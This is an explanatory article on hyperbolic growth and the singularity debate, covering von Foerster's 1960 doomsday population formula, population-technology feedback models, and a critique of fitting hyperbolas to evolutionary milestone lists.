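# Hyperbolic growth, collective intelligence and the singularity debate

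## What hyperbolic growth is, and the claim that one law covers life and technology

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with a power of the size already reached, so the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. World population roughly followed such a curve until about 1970. Some authors go much further and claim that change on Earth has accelerated along a single curve, from the first cells through animals and human societies to computers, and that this curve ends in a "singularity" in this century. They usually explain the acceleration by collective intelligence. They argue that as minds become more numerous, more capable and faster to communicate, they produce more improvements, which then support more numerous and more capable minds.

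Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the claim. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes his "law of accelerating returns" as running from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, Korotayev (2025) fits a hyperbola to billions of years of evolutionary milestones and gets a singularity date of 2027 or 2029, depending on the list of milestones used. He expects the pace to slow from around then. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, trace one accelerating trend through life, humans and civilisations, and infer that evolution must soon change its mode because nothing can reach the singular point.

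Among the critics, Modis (2024) recalls in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* compiling the 28 milestones that Kurzweil later plotted. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Modis's own best fit to them was an S-shaped curve, with the present about halfway along it. Sandberg also covers the economist Robin Hanson, who fitted a few exponential phases to two million years of world output and found that a hyperbola fit worse. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) accepts that AI could speed up AI research but argues that a true singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

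These people disagree about three different questions. The first is whether the curves fit the data, and whether some other curve fits equally well. The second is whether biology and technology share a cause, which a good fit cannot settle. The average wait in a queue also rises hyperbolically as the load nears the server's capacity, but that is no reason to think queues and evolution have a common cause. The third is whether the curve will continue. Korotayev accepts the fit but doubts the curve will continue, as does *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*. Hanson prefers exponential phases to the hyperbola, but thinks another jump in growth could come this century.

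### Four kinds of growth

Doubling times are the easiest way to tell the kinds of growth apart. Suppose that four quantities all start out growing at 1% a year. Their successive doublings then take this many years:

| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Exponential | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Double exponential | 48 | 28 | 20 | 15 |
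| Hyperbolic | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth keeps a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is also constant. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially. The double exponential row depends on the unit of measurement; here the quantity starts at 2 units and follows the equation dA/dt = kA ln A. In the hyperbolic example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

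The double exponential and the hyperbola take about 76 and 75 years, respectively, to double twice, but then they diverge. On the hyperbola, infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. On the double exponential, ten doublings take 166 years and a thousand take 479, and the quantity is still finite at every date.

Kurzweil himself chose the double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give exponential growth. He then assumes that the resources devoted to computation also grow exponentially and multiplies the growth of knowledge by them, so the growth rate rises exponentially too. As evidence, he says that computer power doubled every three years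 early in the twentieth century, every two years in mid-century and every year by the time he wrote.

Sandberg asks why those resources should grow at a steady, independent rate, when better knowledge would presumably enlarge the economy that supplies them. He says any such feedback would produce a singularity in finite time. Korotayev objects that Kurzweil repeatedly calls the pattern in his milestone chart exponential, although an exponential has no singularity and a hyperbola fits the chart far better.

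### The equation and its date

Most of the models in this debate are versions of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the size of whatever grows, k is a constant and r is the growth exponent. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. Different studies use A for world population, knowledge or computing power per dollar, and a good fit for one of these is not evidence about the others.

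The percentage growth rate, g, is dA/dt divided by A, which comes to kA^(r−1). When r is above 1, g therefore rises as A rises. To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and integrate. The quantity A^(1−r) turns out to fall in a straight line, and A becomes infinite when that line hits zero. Written out, with A₀ and g as the size and growth rate at time 0:

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − (r−1)gt)^(1/(r−1))

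The denominator reaches zero, and A reaches infinity, after a time of

1 / ((r−1)g)

which is the time left until the singularity date, t*. With r = 2 and growth of 1% a year, that is 1/(1 × 0.01), or 100 years. This is the hyperbola in the table. After 50 years the quantity has doubled, it grows at 2% a year and 50 years remain. After 90 years it is ten times its first size, grows at 10% a year and has 10 years to go. The product of growth rate and time left never changes, so anyone who repeats the calculation later gets the same date, provided that the equation still holds.

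The date of the singularity is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. At the same 1% growth rate, the singularity is 50 years away if r = 3, 200 years away if r = 1.5 and 1,000 years away if r = 1.1. Finding that the exponent is "somewhat above 1" therefore barely constrains the date.

It is also easy to misread g, which is the growth rate at this instant, not an average over the next doubling. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which AI software improves itself with an exponent of 1.39. If the present growth rate would double capability in 4.5 months by staying constant, the singularity is 16.65 months away, and the first doubling takes only 3.94 months because the rate rises. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

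### When a curve has a singularity date

A power of A is only one possible form for the growth law. Ord replaces it with any function f, so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long the climb to infinity takes. A small step upward of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity date if and only if this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f must stay positive at every value above the starting one, since otherwise growth stops.

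For f(A) = A, the integral of 1/A is ln A, which grows without limit, so exponential growth has no singularity date. For f(A) = A ln A, starting from some A above 1, the integral is ln(ln A). This also grows without limit, but extremely slowly. It is only about 5.2 when A is 1 followed by 80 zeros. So A ln A gives the double exponential growth in the table, which overtakes every exponential but still has no singularity date. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, which is finite, so there is a singularity date.

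The middle case shows that "any feedback" is a little too strong in Sandberg's objection to Kurzweil. Feedback from knowledge to resources produces a singularity if resources rise with some power of knowledge. If they rise only with its logarithm, the result is again A ln A, and Kurzweil's curve stays finite.

Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that growth is hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows faster than an exponential but always stays finite. Growth can also reach a singularity without being hyperbolic, as it does when f(A) = A(ln A)². The blow-up condition depends on f all the way to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range, so a singularity date always rests partly on an assumption about the shape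 of f. Ord adds that real feedback loops run in steps, and that if each step takes at least some minimum time (the generation time), a singularity is impossible however large the steps are.

### What the date means, and what people mean by "singularity"

Nobody expects a population or a technology to become infinite, so a singularity date is the date by which the equation must have stopped describing the world. The equation can still be useful before then. Sandberg compares it with Newton's theory of gravity, which also contains singularities but works very well away from them.

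How much earlier the failure comes depends on its cause. In the example with r = 2, the quantity reaches a thousand times its starting size about five weeks before the date, so a ceiling at that height would leave the curve almost intact for 99 of the 100 years. By contrast, the curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, but population stopped following it around 1970, more than half a century earlier.

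*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes two readings of such dates. Some authors take the date as a sign that growth of this kind cannot last in a finite system. Others, especially in Big History, a field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as one story, think it points to a coming transition. The equation supports only the first, weaker reading, because it contains no term for whatever would slow the growth or replace it. The same work gives reasons for caution about forecasts that seem to have come true. One forecast put a singularity in output per person at 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but the match was a coincidence. The 1960 curve, extended back to a population of one, dates "Adam's birth" to nearly 200 billion years ago.

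The word "singularity" has spread far beyond its mathematical meaning. Sandberg lists nine meanings, five of which matter most here. Kurzweil uses it to mean accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and society changes with it. Sandberg credits a 1993 essay by the writer Vernor Vinge with coining the term. Vinge used it partly to mean a point beyond which nobody can foresee what follows, because change is too fast or the minds driving it are too far above ours. Another meaning is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and its successors would improve in the same way.

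For Modis the singularity is an inflection point, the moment on an S-shaped curve when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Only the last of the five is a mathematical infinity, a rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time, and Sandberg finds few if any people who think it plausible. (His other four are self-improving technology, the arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, and a crisis that growing complexity brings on.)

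One of these meanings can hold without the others. Exponential growth is enough for accelerating change, but it does not reach infinity at a finite time and has no inflection point. An intelligence explosion could start in a single laboratory after centuries of steady growth elsewhere. Sandberg doubts that long historical series can support or refute either an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. If he is right, even a perfect fit to the history of life would neither strengthen nor weaken Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

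### Nodes and collective intelligence

Explaining the proposed cause of this acceleration requires four terms. A node is one unit that processes information inside a larger system, such as a neuron in a brain, a person in a society or an AI agent in a group of agents. Node number is how many nodes there are, and node quality is how much each can do alone. Collective intelligence is the ability of the whole group, rather than any one member, to solve problems.

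The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* gives rough figures for the brain, in which the nodes are about 10^11 neurons. As a crude measure of node quality, Kurzweil estimates that each neuron performs 10^8 calculations a second, based on 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 transactions a second per connection and 1,000 calculations per transaction. Recognising a face is collective intelligence in this sense, because no neuron can do it alone.

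In a society, the number of nodes is the population or, for invention, the number of researchers. Quality is what health, schooling and tools allow each person to do. A team shows collective intelligence when it designs an airliner that no member could design alone. The source of growth can also shift between number and quality. Francis Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, suggests that the hyperbolic growth once visible in population may have shifted to "human potential", as people became healthier, better educated and more able to innovate.

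With AI, the number of nodes is the number of agents running at once, and quality is the ability of each agent. A group of agents that divides up a software project and checks its work has its own collective intelligence. Number and quality are easy to confuse here. Ord discusses models in which total AI labour equals computing power times how efficiently the software uses it. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work without making any agent cleverer. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and points out that these models leave out the intelligence explosion itself.

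Multiplying the number of people by the quality of each brain also does not measure collective intelligence, because the total would be the same if those people had never met. Kurzweil, for example, estimates a brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second for functional purposes and multiplies it by ten billion people to get 10^26 for the human race.

Let A be the number of nodes. If every added node raises the percentage growth rate g by the same amount, then g is proportional to A, r equals 2, and growth is hyperbolic. If added nodes don't change g, growth is exponential and there is no singularity date.

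## Population and technology as a feedback loop

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot found a growth exponent of almost exactly 2 in world population estimates covering two thousand years. They published the result in *Science* on 4 November 1960 as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

### The doomsday formula

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser, because its members compete for food and attract predators. This assumption gives the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. The curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles quite well, and Raymond Pearl and others applied it to people too. World population then passed one predicted ceiling after another, as *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts.

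Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed this pattern to cooperation. They argued that flies can only compete because they cannot coordinate, whereas people can communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition copes better with hunger, disease and bad weather, so the growth rate should rise with population. They cited the growth of cities and mass communication as support but did not measure coalitions, so their data could test the shape of the growth curve but not their explanation for it.

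They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula, with t as the year:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates differ from the curve by about 7% (root mean square). The power of 0.99 corresponds to a growth exponent of r = 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01. For a population of a few billion, each extra billion people adds roughly half a percentage point to annual growth.

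The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming an exact day was not serious. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, though 2026.87 does fall in mid-November. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really expect infinite growth and meant the equation as an illustration.

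He and his colleagues did take the fit seriously, though. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his own time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This test is weaker than it sounds, because Charlemagne would also have needed the right type of curve, which they chose using another thousand years of data.

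### The formula and the real numbers

For later years, the formula gives the following populations, in billions. The real figures for 1927, 1974 and 1987 are the milestones in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Real population | Real compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 7% above |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
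| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 14% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

For about three decades after publication, there were more people than the formula predicted. The population fell below the prediction in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). That year was halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

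The growth rate fell below the formula's much earlier than the total did. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2% a year, against 1.7% on the formula. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, when the formula required 2.1%. The acceleration was therefore over in the 1970s, but the population was by then far enough above the curve to stay above it for almost twenty more years. This is also why accounts give such different dates for the formula's failure. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that growth peaked in the early 1960s, while Yakovenko, who fits a new hyperbola with a singularity in 2030, finds that the population follows it until about 2000.

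About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's formula gave 205 billion for the start of that year. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports the outcome but mistakenly describes the model as exponential. Exponential growth stays finite at every date, so it would never have produced a doomsday.

The failure looks just as bad if one ignores the dates and compares growth rates at a given population size. At 8.3 billion people, the 1960 equation gives growth of about 4.5% a year, but the population has grown by about 0.9% a year since it passed eight billion in 2022.

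### What the critics answered

*Science* received objections within months and printed a set of letters in March 1961, with a reply from the three authors, under the title *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). Popular Science reports that letter writers called the prediction "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". According to IBTimes UK, some commentators took the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to growing fears about population.

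A more useful objection, which IBTimes UK also summarises, was that the model ignored practical limits on how fast a population can grow. The formula's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before its end date, which gives 5% in 2007, about twenty years before the end, and 14% in 2020. Even the countries with the highest birth rates have had only about five births a year for every hundred people, so a population could not grow much faster than 5% a year even if nobody died. The curve therefore had to fail by about 2007, however many children people wanted.

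Although the demographers were right that growth would slow, their forecasts were worse than the hyperbola for about two decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes Javier Birchenall, an economist who looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026. He found that the hyperbola consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The argument went on for decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1975 contribution called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one of his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was indeed ahead of schedule in 1987, as the table shows, but the growth rate had been below the curve for years.

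### From ideas to a squared population

Coalitions explain the precise exponent only vaguely. Economists later supplied a more definite explanation, in which technology determines how many people can live and people produce technology. The simplest version has three steps.

Let T be the level of technology, measured so that the land can support N = sT people at a bare subsistence income, where s is a constant. Thomas Malthus assumed that when a better plough or a new crop produces more food, more children survive, and the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Under this assumption, population grows in proportion to technology over long periods.

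Next, suppose that people have ideas in proportion to their number, and that each idea improves existing technology by a certain percentage. With b as a constant, this gives

dT/dt = bTN

Since N is always s times T, its growth is s times the growth of T. So dN/dt = sbTN, and because sT is just N,

dN/dt = bN²

which is the hyperbolic equation with r = 2 and k = b.

The hyperbolic result depends mostly on the second step, which assumes that each idea improves technology by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The reason for assuming this is that using an idea does not use it up, so one farmer's better plough can help every other farmer. If each idea added a fixed amount, the second equation would be dT/dt = bN, and population would grow in proportion to N, which is ordinary exponential growth. If an idea's contribution rose with the square root of existing technology, r would be 1.5,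 which is still hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires that ideas build on each other, as well as that more people have more ideas.

The economist Michael Kremer published the standard version in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He adds the assumption that land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. If output rises with N to the power α, where α is below 1, the population the land can support rises with T to the power 1/(1−α). The constant k becomes b/(1−α), which is three times b if α is two-thirds, but r is still 2.

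### Kremer's isolated regions

Kremer compared his model with population estimates going back to one million BCE and found that growth rates rose roughly with population for most of that time. This is close to what von Foerster had found. Doubts about ancient population figures, which a later section discusses, apply to both results.

His other test compares regions rather than following one population over time. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas began to divide the inhabited world into isolated regions: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and the small Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If the model is right, larger regions should have started with more people, who should have produced more ideas. By the time European ships ended the isolation, from about 1500 onwards, those regions should have had better technology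 and denser populations.

That is broadly what Kremer found. In 1500 the Old World had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about one for every three square kilometres, and Australia about one for every forty. Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and farming, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the bone tools and boomerangs found on the mainland. The population of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

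This is probably the best evidence for the loop, because the regions could not copy one another and the ranking does not depend on any fitted curve. It is also only five cases. Eurasia was not just bigger than the other regions but also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have helped it even with the same number of inventors. Tasmania is awkward in two ways. Estimates of its population are so uncertain that it may have been as densely populated as Australia, or more so. And its people seem to have lost tools that their ancestors had, whereas in Kremer's equation technology can grow slowly but can never shrink. (Joseph Henrich's model of how small groups lose skills, which comes later, addresses this.)

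The Russian researcher S. V. Tsirel objects to the idea that every thousand people contain the same number of equally good inventors. He says most inventions came from a few places at special times, such as ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and England during the Industrial Revolution, while huge regions invented little. This is hard to deny, but it weakens the model more for particular countries than for the world as a whole, where inventions spread and the bursts may average out over centuries. If they do, contact between places matters as well as the number of people, and N doesn't measure contact.

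### Korotayev's compact model

Korotayev, working with Artemy Malkov and Daria Khalturina, dropped the assumption that people always live at subsistence. In their compact model, S is the surplus that each person produces above subsistence, and a and b are constants:

dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bSN

The first equation describes a population that grows faster when people are better off. In the second, people produce ideas that raise the surplus, and they produce them faster when the population or the surplus is larger.

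The right-hand sides differ only in their constants, so S rises by b/a for each person added. If the surplus was close to zero when the population was very small, S is roughly (b/a)N at all later times. Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = bN², so population again grows hyperbolically, but now incomes rise too. The total surplus is S times N, which grows with the square of population, so production should also grow faster than population.

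The three authors report that the model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BCE to 1962 CE. But almost all the growth in that period came in its last few centuries, so a model that matches those centuries can reach that figure even if it fits much of the earlier history poorly.

Several other theories lead to much the same equation. A. V. Podlazov emphasizes life-saving knowledge, which he thinks spread fastest when distant peoples rarely met. Sergei Kapitsa attributes growth to the exchange of information across humanity as a whole and thinks resources hardly matter. These theories and von Foerster's coalitions can all produce growth in proportion to N², so we cannot use population figures to tell them apart.

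### Why the loop broke

All these models assume that better technology leads to more people. In the second half of the twentieth century, this stopped being true.

Part of the reason is how technology had raised the population. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive. Families were not having many more children than before. This is still a feedback from knowledge to population, but it eventually stops because death rates can only fall so far.

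People then also chose to have fewer children. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Once most children survived, parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Families also moved to cities, where children still had to be fed but could not help with farm work. Women gained education, paid work and contraception, which demographers count among the biggest causes of the fall in births. Meanwhile, the Green Revolution was producing much more food from the same land. On Malthus's assumption, the population should have grown until there was no more food per person than before, but it did not.

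"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism named after the thermostat, which would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. It suggested, among other measures, heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK notes, although most countries did not need such controls. China and India did use coercion, but Spears thinks that birth rates there would probably have fallen without it.

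The equation N = sT no longer holds, since T can keep rising while N levels off or shrinks. The equation for ideas, dT/dt = bTN, may still hold, but with a constant N it makes technology grow at a constant percentage rate. Technology then keeps improving without reaching a singularity at any finite date.

Both Kremer and Korotayev's group knew this and extended their models to cover it. Kremer lets population growth rise with income at first and then fall once people are rich enough. Korotayev's group multiplies population growth by (1 − L), where L is the share of people who can read, so growth fades as literacy becomes universal. These versions can follow the population past the 1960s, but this is not a successful prediction, because Kremer and Korotayev's group already knew about the transition and built it into their models.

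### The cancelled singularity

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies the same argument to economic growth. Alexander argues that for most of history, a richer society could feed more people, who made more discoveries and so made society richer still, which kept growth accelerating. When population growth slowed in the 1960s, the economy lost this way of turning wealth into researchers. Machines from the Industrial Revolution had made up for some of the missing people, but they could not do research. Societies could still move a larger share of their people into research, but that shift slowed as well.

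Alexander suggests that AI might restore the missing link by turning money directly into researchers. Li and colleagues likewise say that hyperbolic growth returns as a hypothesis about software. A later section examines this hypothesis.

In the SSC Podcast (2019), an audio version of his blog, he labels the argument "very speculative" and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with most of the good ideas. The demographic half of the argument is well supported, but the half about economic growth also depends on the claim that the number of researchers limited progress.

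"Cancelled" is also too strong, at least on Kremer's equations. The fall in births prevented a great acceleration, but there would have been no singularity even if families had stayed as large as ever. Population growth would still have hit its biological ceiling of a few per cent a year, and from then on N would have grown exponentially at best. With dT/dt = bTN, the growth rate of technology would then have risen exponentially too, making technology's growth double exponential, which is extremely fast but has no singularity date.

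### The feedback in earlier centuries

The forecast failed because the relation between people and technology changed. This refutes the claim that one equation with fixed constants governs population size at all times, but it does not settle whether the feedback operated before the change. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, finds that the formula fits the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. That period is shorter than von Foerster supposed.

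Yakovenko reaches a similar conclusion with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. In his account the population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. After that it grew faster than exponentially, following

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T is now those 2,800 years, not technology, and C is a constant. The first term is ordinary exponential growth, and the second is the squared term of the feedback models. Around 1700 the squared term became about four times as strong, and from then until 2000 the population followed a hyperbola closely. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If that is right, the constant k depends on things that neither von Foerster nor Kremer put in their equations, such as a cheap new source of energy. The squared term itself appears on both sides of the jump, which is what one would expect if the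 feedback was real but varied in strength.

Birchenall makes a similar point. According to Nautilus, he calculates that a forecaster in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. That is hard to reconcile with Yakovenko's account of slow, smooth early growth, and the disagreement depends on how far one trusts the estimates of early populations. But in both accounts, no single hyperbola fits the whole of human history. Birchenall thinks von Foerster mistook the temporary conditions of his own time for permanent ones.

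Even a better curve can go wrong soon after its last data point. Yakovenko bends his hyperbola so that it avoids infinity, and predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the 2026 figure is already about 8.3 billion. Some of the gap may come from his use of a World Bank series that runs slightly below the United Nations figures, but the United Nations also expects around 10 billion people by 2100. Like the 1960 curve, his is weak because it leaves out births, deaths and decisions about family size, which are what changed in the 1960s.

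## Milestone lists from the first cells to the computer

Population estimates cover only human history, so the claim that life before humans accelerated along the same curve rests on milestone series, dated lists of major events such as the first cells, the first mammals and the first computers. When Korotayev plotted two of these lists, the events fell almost exactly on a hyperbola covering billions of years. This looks like the strongest evidence for a single law, but much of the fit comes from how analysts make the graph.

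### From a list of events to a curve

The compiler of a milestone series chooses and dates the events. The analyst then measures the gap between each event and the next, and takes one divided by the gap as the pace of change, so a gap of 100 years means a pace of 0.01 milestones a year. Finally, the analyst chooses a singularity date, t*, and plots each pace against the time from the start of its gap to t*.

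Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots the gaps between milestones, which shrink from billions of years to a few years or decades. He printed several versions. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, complains that the source of one is "entirely obscure". Another, "Canonical Milestones", uses the list Modis compiled, so anyone can check its dates.

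In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) openly describes the weaknesses of that list. He collected 302 events from 15 timelines, only 12 of which were independent. One timeline came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Modis then looked for clusters of events and made each cluster one milestone with an average date. This is why the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears about 55 million years ago on his list, some 11 million years too late.

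Korotayev used a version with 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way ten billion years ago to the Internet and the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995. He looked for the t* that gave the best fit, and found

pace = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year and the pace is in milestones per year. (He also fitted a power for the time left, but it came out at 1.003, so he dropped it.) R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.9989.

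Under the formula, each gap lasts just under half the time from its start to 2029. The table compares some of Modis's gaps with the formula, including the two gaps that fit it worst, which begin with the first mammals and the first stone tools.

| Milestone | Time left until 2029 (years) | Gap to next milestone | Gap on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
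| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Industrial Revolution | 254 | 125 | 124 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 79 | 45 | 38 |

### Panov's shrinking steps

Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled his own list at about the same time. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", beginning with the origin of life four billion years ago and continuing through an oxygen crisis, the Cambrian explosion of animal life, and the rise of reptiles and then mammals. The human part runs from stone tools through farming, cities and printing to the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev fits the pace of these revolutions with the formula 1.886/(2027 − t), with an R² of 0.9991.

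Panov himself counted steps rather than fitting a curve to the pace. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, gives his formula:

t_n = t* − T / α^n

Here t_n is the date of revolution number n, T is the four billion years since life began, and α is the ratio of each gap to the next. Panov found α = 2.67 and t* = 2004. The time left before t* therefore falls from 4 billion years to 1.5 billion after one step, 560 million after two and 210 million after three. Panov's list ends after 19 steps, when the formula leaves about 30 years. Three more steps would cut that to about 20 months. Infinitely many further steps would fit into those 20 months, so the series has a singularity date.

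The first three steps land close to Panov's dates for the oxygen crisis, the Cambrian explosion and the rise of the reptiles, but later steps can be far off. If the sequence starts at exactly four billion years, the twelfth step falls about 30,000 years before 2004, but Panov dates the matching event, the beginning of farming, to between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago.

Steps that shrink by a constant factor always produce a hyperbola. Suppose that x years are left at one milestone and x/α years at the next. The gap is then x(α − 1)/α, so the pace is

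(α / (α − 1)) / x

which is a constant divided by the time left. If α is 2, the constant is also 2, close to Korotayev's 2.054.

Modis describes his milestones as exponential, while Korotayev insists that they are hyperbolic. The difference depends on what the pace is plotted against. Modis plots it against the number of the milestone, and it roughly doubles with each one, which is exponential growth. But each step takes less time than the last, so the growth is hyperbolic when plotted against time. When Modis extended his "exponential" forwards, it implied a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later.

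### An invented list with the same result

One way to test the method is to apply it to dates that aren't based on historical events. Suppose 27 dates fall 5, 2 and 1 billion years before 2027, then 500, 200 and 100 million years before it, and so on down to 50, 20 and 10 years. The numbers follow the 1, 2, 5 pattern of coins and banknotes. Fitting this list in the same way, with t* at 2027, gives the bottom row of the following table.

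| List | Constant | Power of the time left | R² of hyperbola | R² of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054 | 1.003 | 0.9989 | 0.28 |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 0.9991 | not given |
| Invented | 1.90 | 1.001 | 0.9998 | 0.27 |

The invented list fits the hyperbola better than the real lists do, and it fits an exponential as badly as they do. Korotayev is right that an exponential in time cannot describe Modis's list, but this does not show that evolution is hyperbolic. Any list with about the same number of events in each tenfold range of elapsed time will fit a hyperbola well and an exponential badly. Modis's list follows this pattern, with roughly three milestones between ten billion and one billion years ago and roughly three between a thousand and a hundred years ago.

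Part of the reason is that both axes use the same dates. The next event must come before t*, so a gap can't be longer than the time left, and no point can fall below a pace of one divided by the time left. Points could rise far above that line if a list had two milestones close together in the distant past, but compilers usually merge such events. Modis sorted his 302 events into logarithmic time buckets, which span hundreds of millions of years early on and only decades near the present. Taking one milestone from each cluster in these buckets tends to spread the milestones evenly over the powers of ten, which is enough to produce the hyperbola.

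The high R² is also less impressive than it looks. It compares the scatter around the curve with the whole range of the data, and here the time left ranges from ten billion years to 79 years. Against a range of eight powers of ten, a 50% error in one gap is tiny. Two published versions of Modis's list even give different dates for the same events. In one, people learn to start fires 19,200 years ago and invent agriculture 11,000 years ago. In the other, the two dates are swapped. The swap doesn't change the curve, because the curve uses only the dates.

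Billions of years of evolution don't help to fix the singularity date either. Moving t* from 2029 to 2129 changes the time from the first stone tools to the singularity from 2,200,029 years to 2,200,129. Only the milestones of the last few centuries are useful for distinguishing these two dates, so the result depends on a few choices about recent history. The choice of data and method can move the date by decades. Panov calculated 2004 from his whole list and 2064 from the human part alone, while Korotayev calculated 2027 from the whole list.

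The acceleration may still be real. It took billions of years to get from the first cells to animals, and only a couple of centuries to get from steam engines to the Internet. But the fit adds very little to that familiar observation.

### Memory and independent lists

People may also list recent events more densely because they remember them better. Modis raises this objection against his own data. Someone told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. If events seem less important the further away they are in time, he says, that alone could explain why the list grows denser toward the present.

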